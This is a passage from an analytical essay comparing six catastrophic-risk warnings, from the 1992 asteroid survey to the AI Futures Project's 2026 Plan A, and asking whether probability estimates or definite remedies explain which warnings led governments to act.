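The plan's main weakness is political. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that the story assumes the American government makes wise choices, while every other country follows its own interests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. He reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, somewhat below the 5 to 20 per cent given elsewhere. He also reports that they put the chance of the agreement failing or being badly weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent. On these estimates, the chance that governments make the agreement and keep it working for a decade is only about 2 to 8 per cent.

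A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the group had overlooked the related possibility that, if voters became frightened of AI, a president would find it simpler to take over the AI companies than to negotiate with China. Kokotajlo himself changed part of the remedy within three weeks of publication. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

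Plan A's format may also have limited its readership. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, much preferred it to the earlier forecast but thought only the most committed readers would finish it, partly because it had no executive summary. The group had warned in an article on scenarios that busy policymakers need a short list of main ideas. However, Alexander writes that the group moved the part about dividing up galaxies out of the main text to avoid putting off readers in Washington.

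Semafor reported that people who want faster AI development had already criticised the plan. Kokotajlo seemed to expect a poor response from officials, but he told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Alexander hopes the plan will be ready when a crisis makes governments look for one, a reason closer to Kingdon's account of policy windows. If that is the plan's purpose, the lack of an agreement so far doesn't mean it has failed.

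These two publications are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because largely the same people warned about the same danger, first without a remedy and then with one. But the plan benefited from the forecast's fame, and AI changed a great deal in the fifteen months between them. It is also much harder for officials to agree to sign a treaty than to read a story.

### The six warnings side by side

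| Warning | Usable estimate? | Proposed remedy? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids (1992) | Yes, one to several catastrophic impacts per million years | Yes, telescopes for about $300 million over 25 years | Survey target after 6 years, deflection test after 30 |
| Large eruptions (2022) | Yes, about one in six this century | Partly, monitoring and research but nothing proven against worldwide cooling | No programme comparable to planetary defence |
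| Pandemics (2016 and 2019) | Yes, an average loss of about $60 billion a year | Yes, $4.5 billion a year and seven actions | Most countries poorly prepared in 2020 |
| Mirror life (2024) | No | Yes, don't make it or fund it | Some researchers stopped at once, UNESCO committee backed a moratorium in 2025 |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Partly, a likely date but no clear probability of catastrophe | No, deliberately | Millions of readers, no clear change in policy |
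| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | Partly, disputed estimates for different responses | Yes, a US–China slowdown | No agreement in the first five months |

The warnings about asteroids and mirror life led most clearly to action. Both had a definite remedy, but only the asteroid warning had a probability. The table fits premise 2 better than premise 3, though the pandemic warning is a serious exception because it included everything advised and still led less clearly to action.

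The pattern could easily be chance. Four of the six warnings had a definite remedy. If remedies made no difference and the two warnings that led to action were a random pick from the six, both would have had a definite remedy 40 per cent of the time. Counting the eruption proposals as a definite remedy raises that figure to 67 per cent.

Cost and opposition explain the results at least as well as numbers and remedies do. Planetary defence was cheap for decades, and no industry loses money when NASA finds an asteroid. Very few laboratories wanted to make mirror bacteria, and some of the people who would have had to stop helped write the warning. Pandemic preparation costs billions every year, and if it works, voters may never notice. Plan A would restrict some of the richest companies in the world and require two rival governments to trust the inspections. Officials might well have responded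 to each warning as they did even if none had proposed a remedy.

Some dangers are also easier to see. Astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter two years after *The Spaceguard Survey*, and Hollywood released two films about impacts in 1998, the year NASA set its target. By contrast, there hasn't been a magnitude-7 eruption for two centuries.

The warnings also differ widely in age. Five months after Morrison's group reported, asteroids would have had the same entry as Plan A in the last column. Cassidy and Mani's article is about four years old, and four years after Morrison's group reported, NASA still hadn't set its survey target. Someone drawing up this table in 1996 might have cited asteroids as a warning that officials ignored despite a good estimate and a cheap remedy.

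All six warnings are well known, and people remember a warning partly because of what happened next. The 1976 swine flu warning is less familiar and fits the advice badly, because it came with a remedy but no estimate and led very quickly to the wrong action. Early that year, an outbreak killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The head of the US Centers for Disease Control recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford agreed within weeks. About 45 million people had the vaccine before the government suspended the programme that December, after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness, and the pandemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the decision for the government, criticised officials for not pressing the experts on how likely a pandemic was.

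A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the 95 risks on the UK's 2026 register. Researchers could record now which risks have a definite remedy, what each remedy would cost and who would oppose it, then check in ten years what the government had spent on each risk. This would test only whether remedies matter, because officials have already estimated the likelihood of every risk on the register. To test whether estimates matter, researchers would also need a list of the risks that officials considered and left off.
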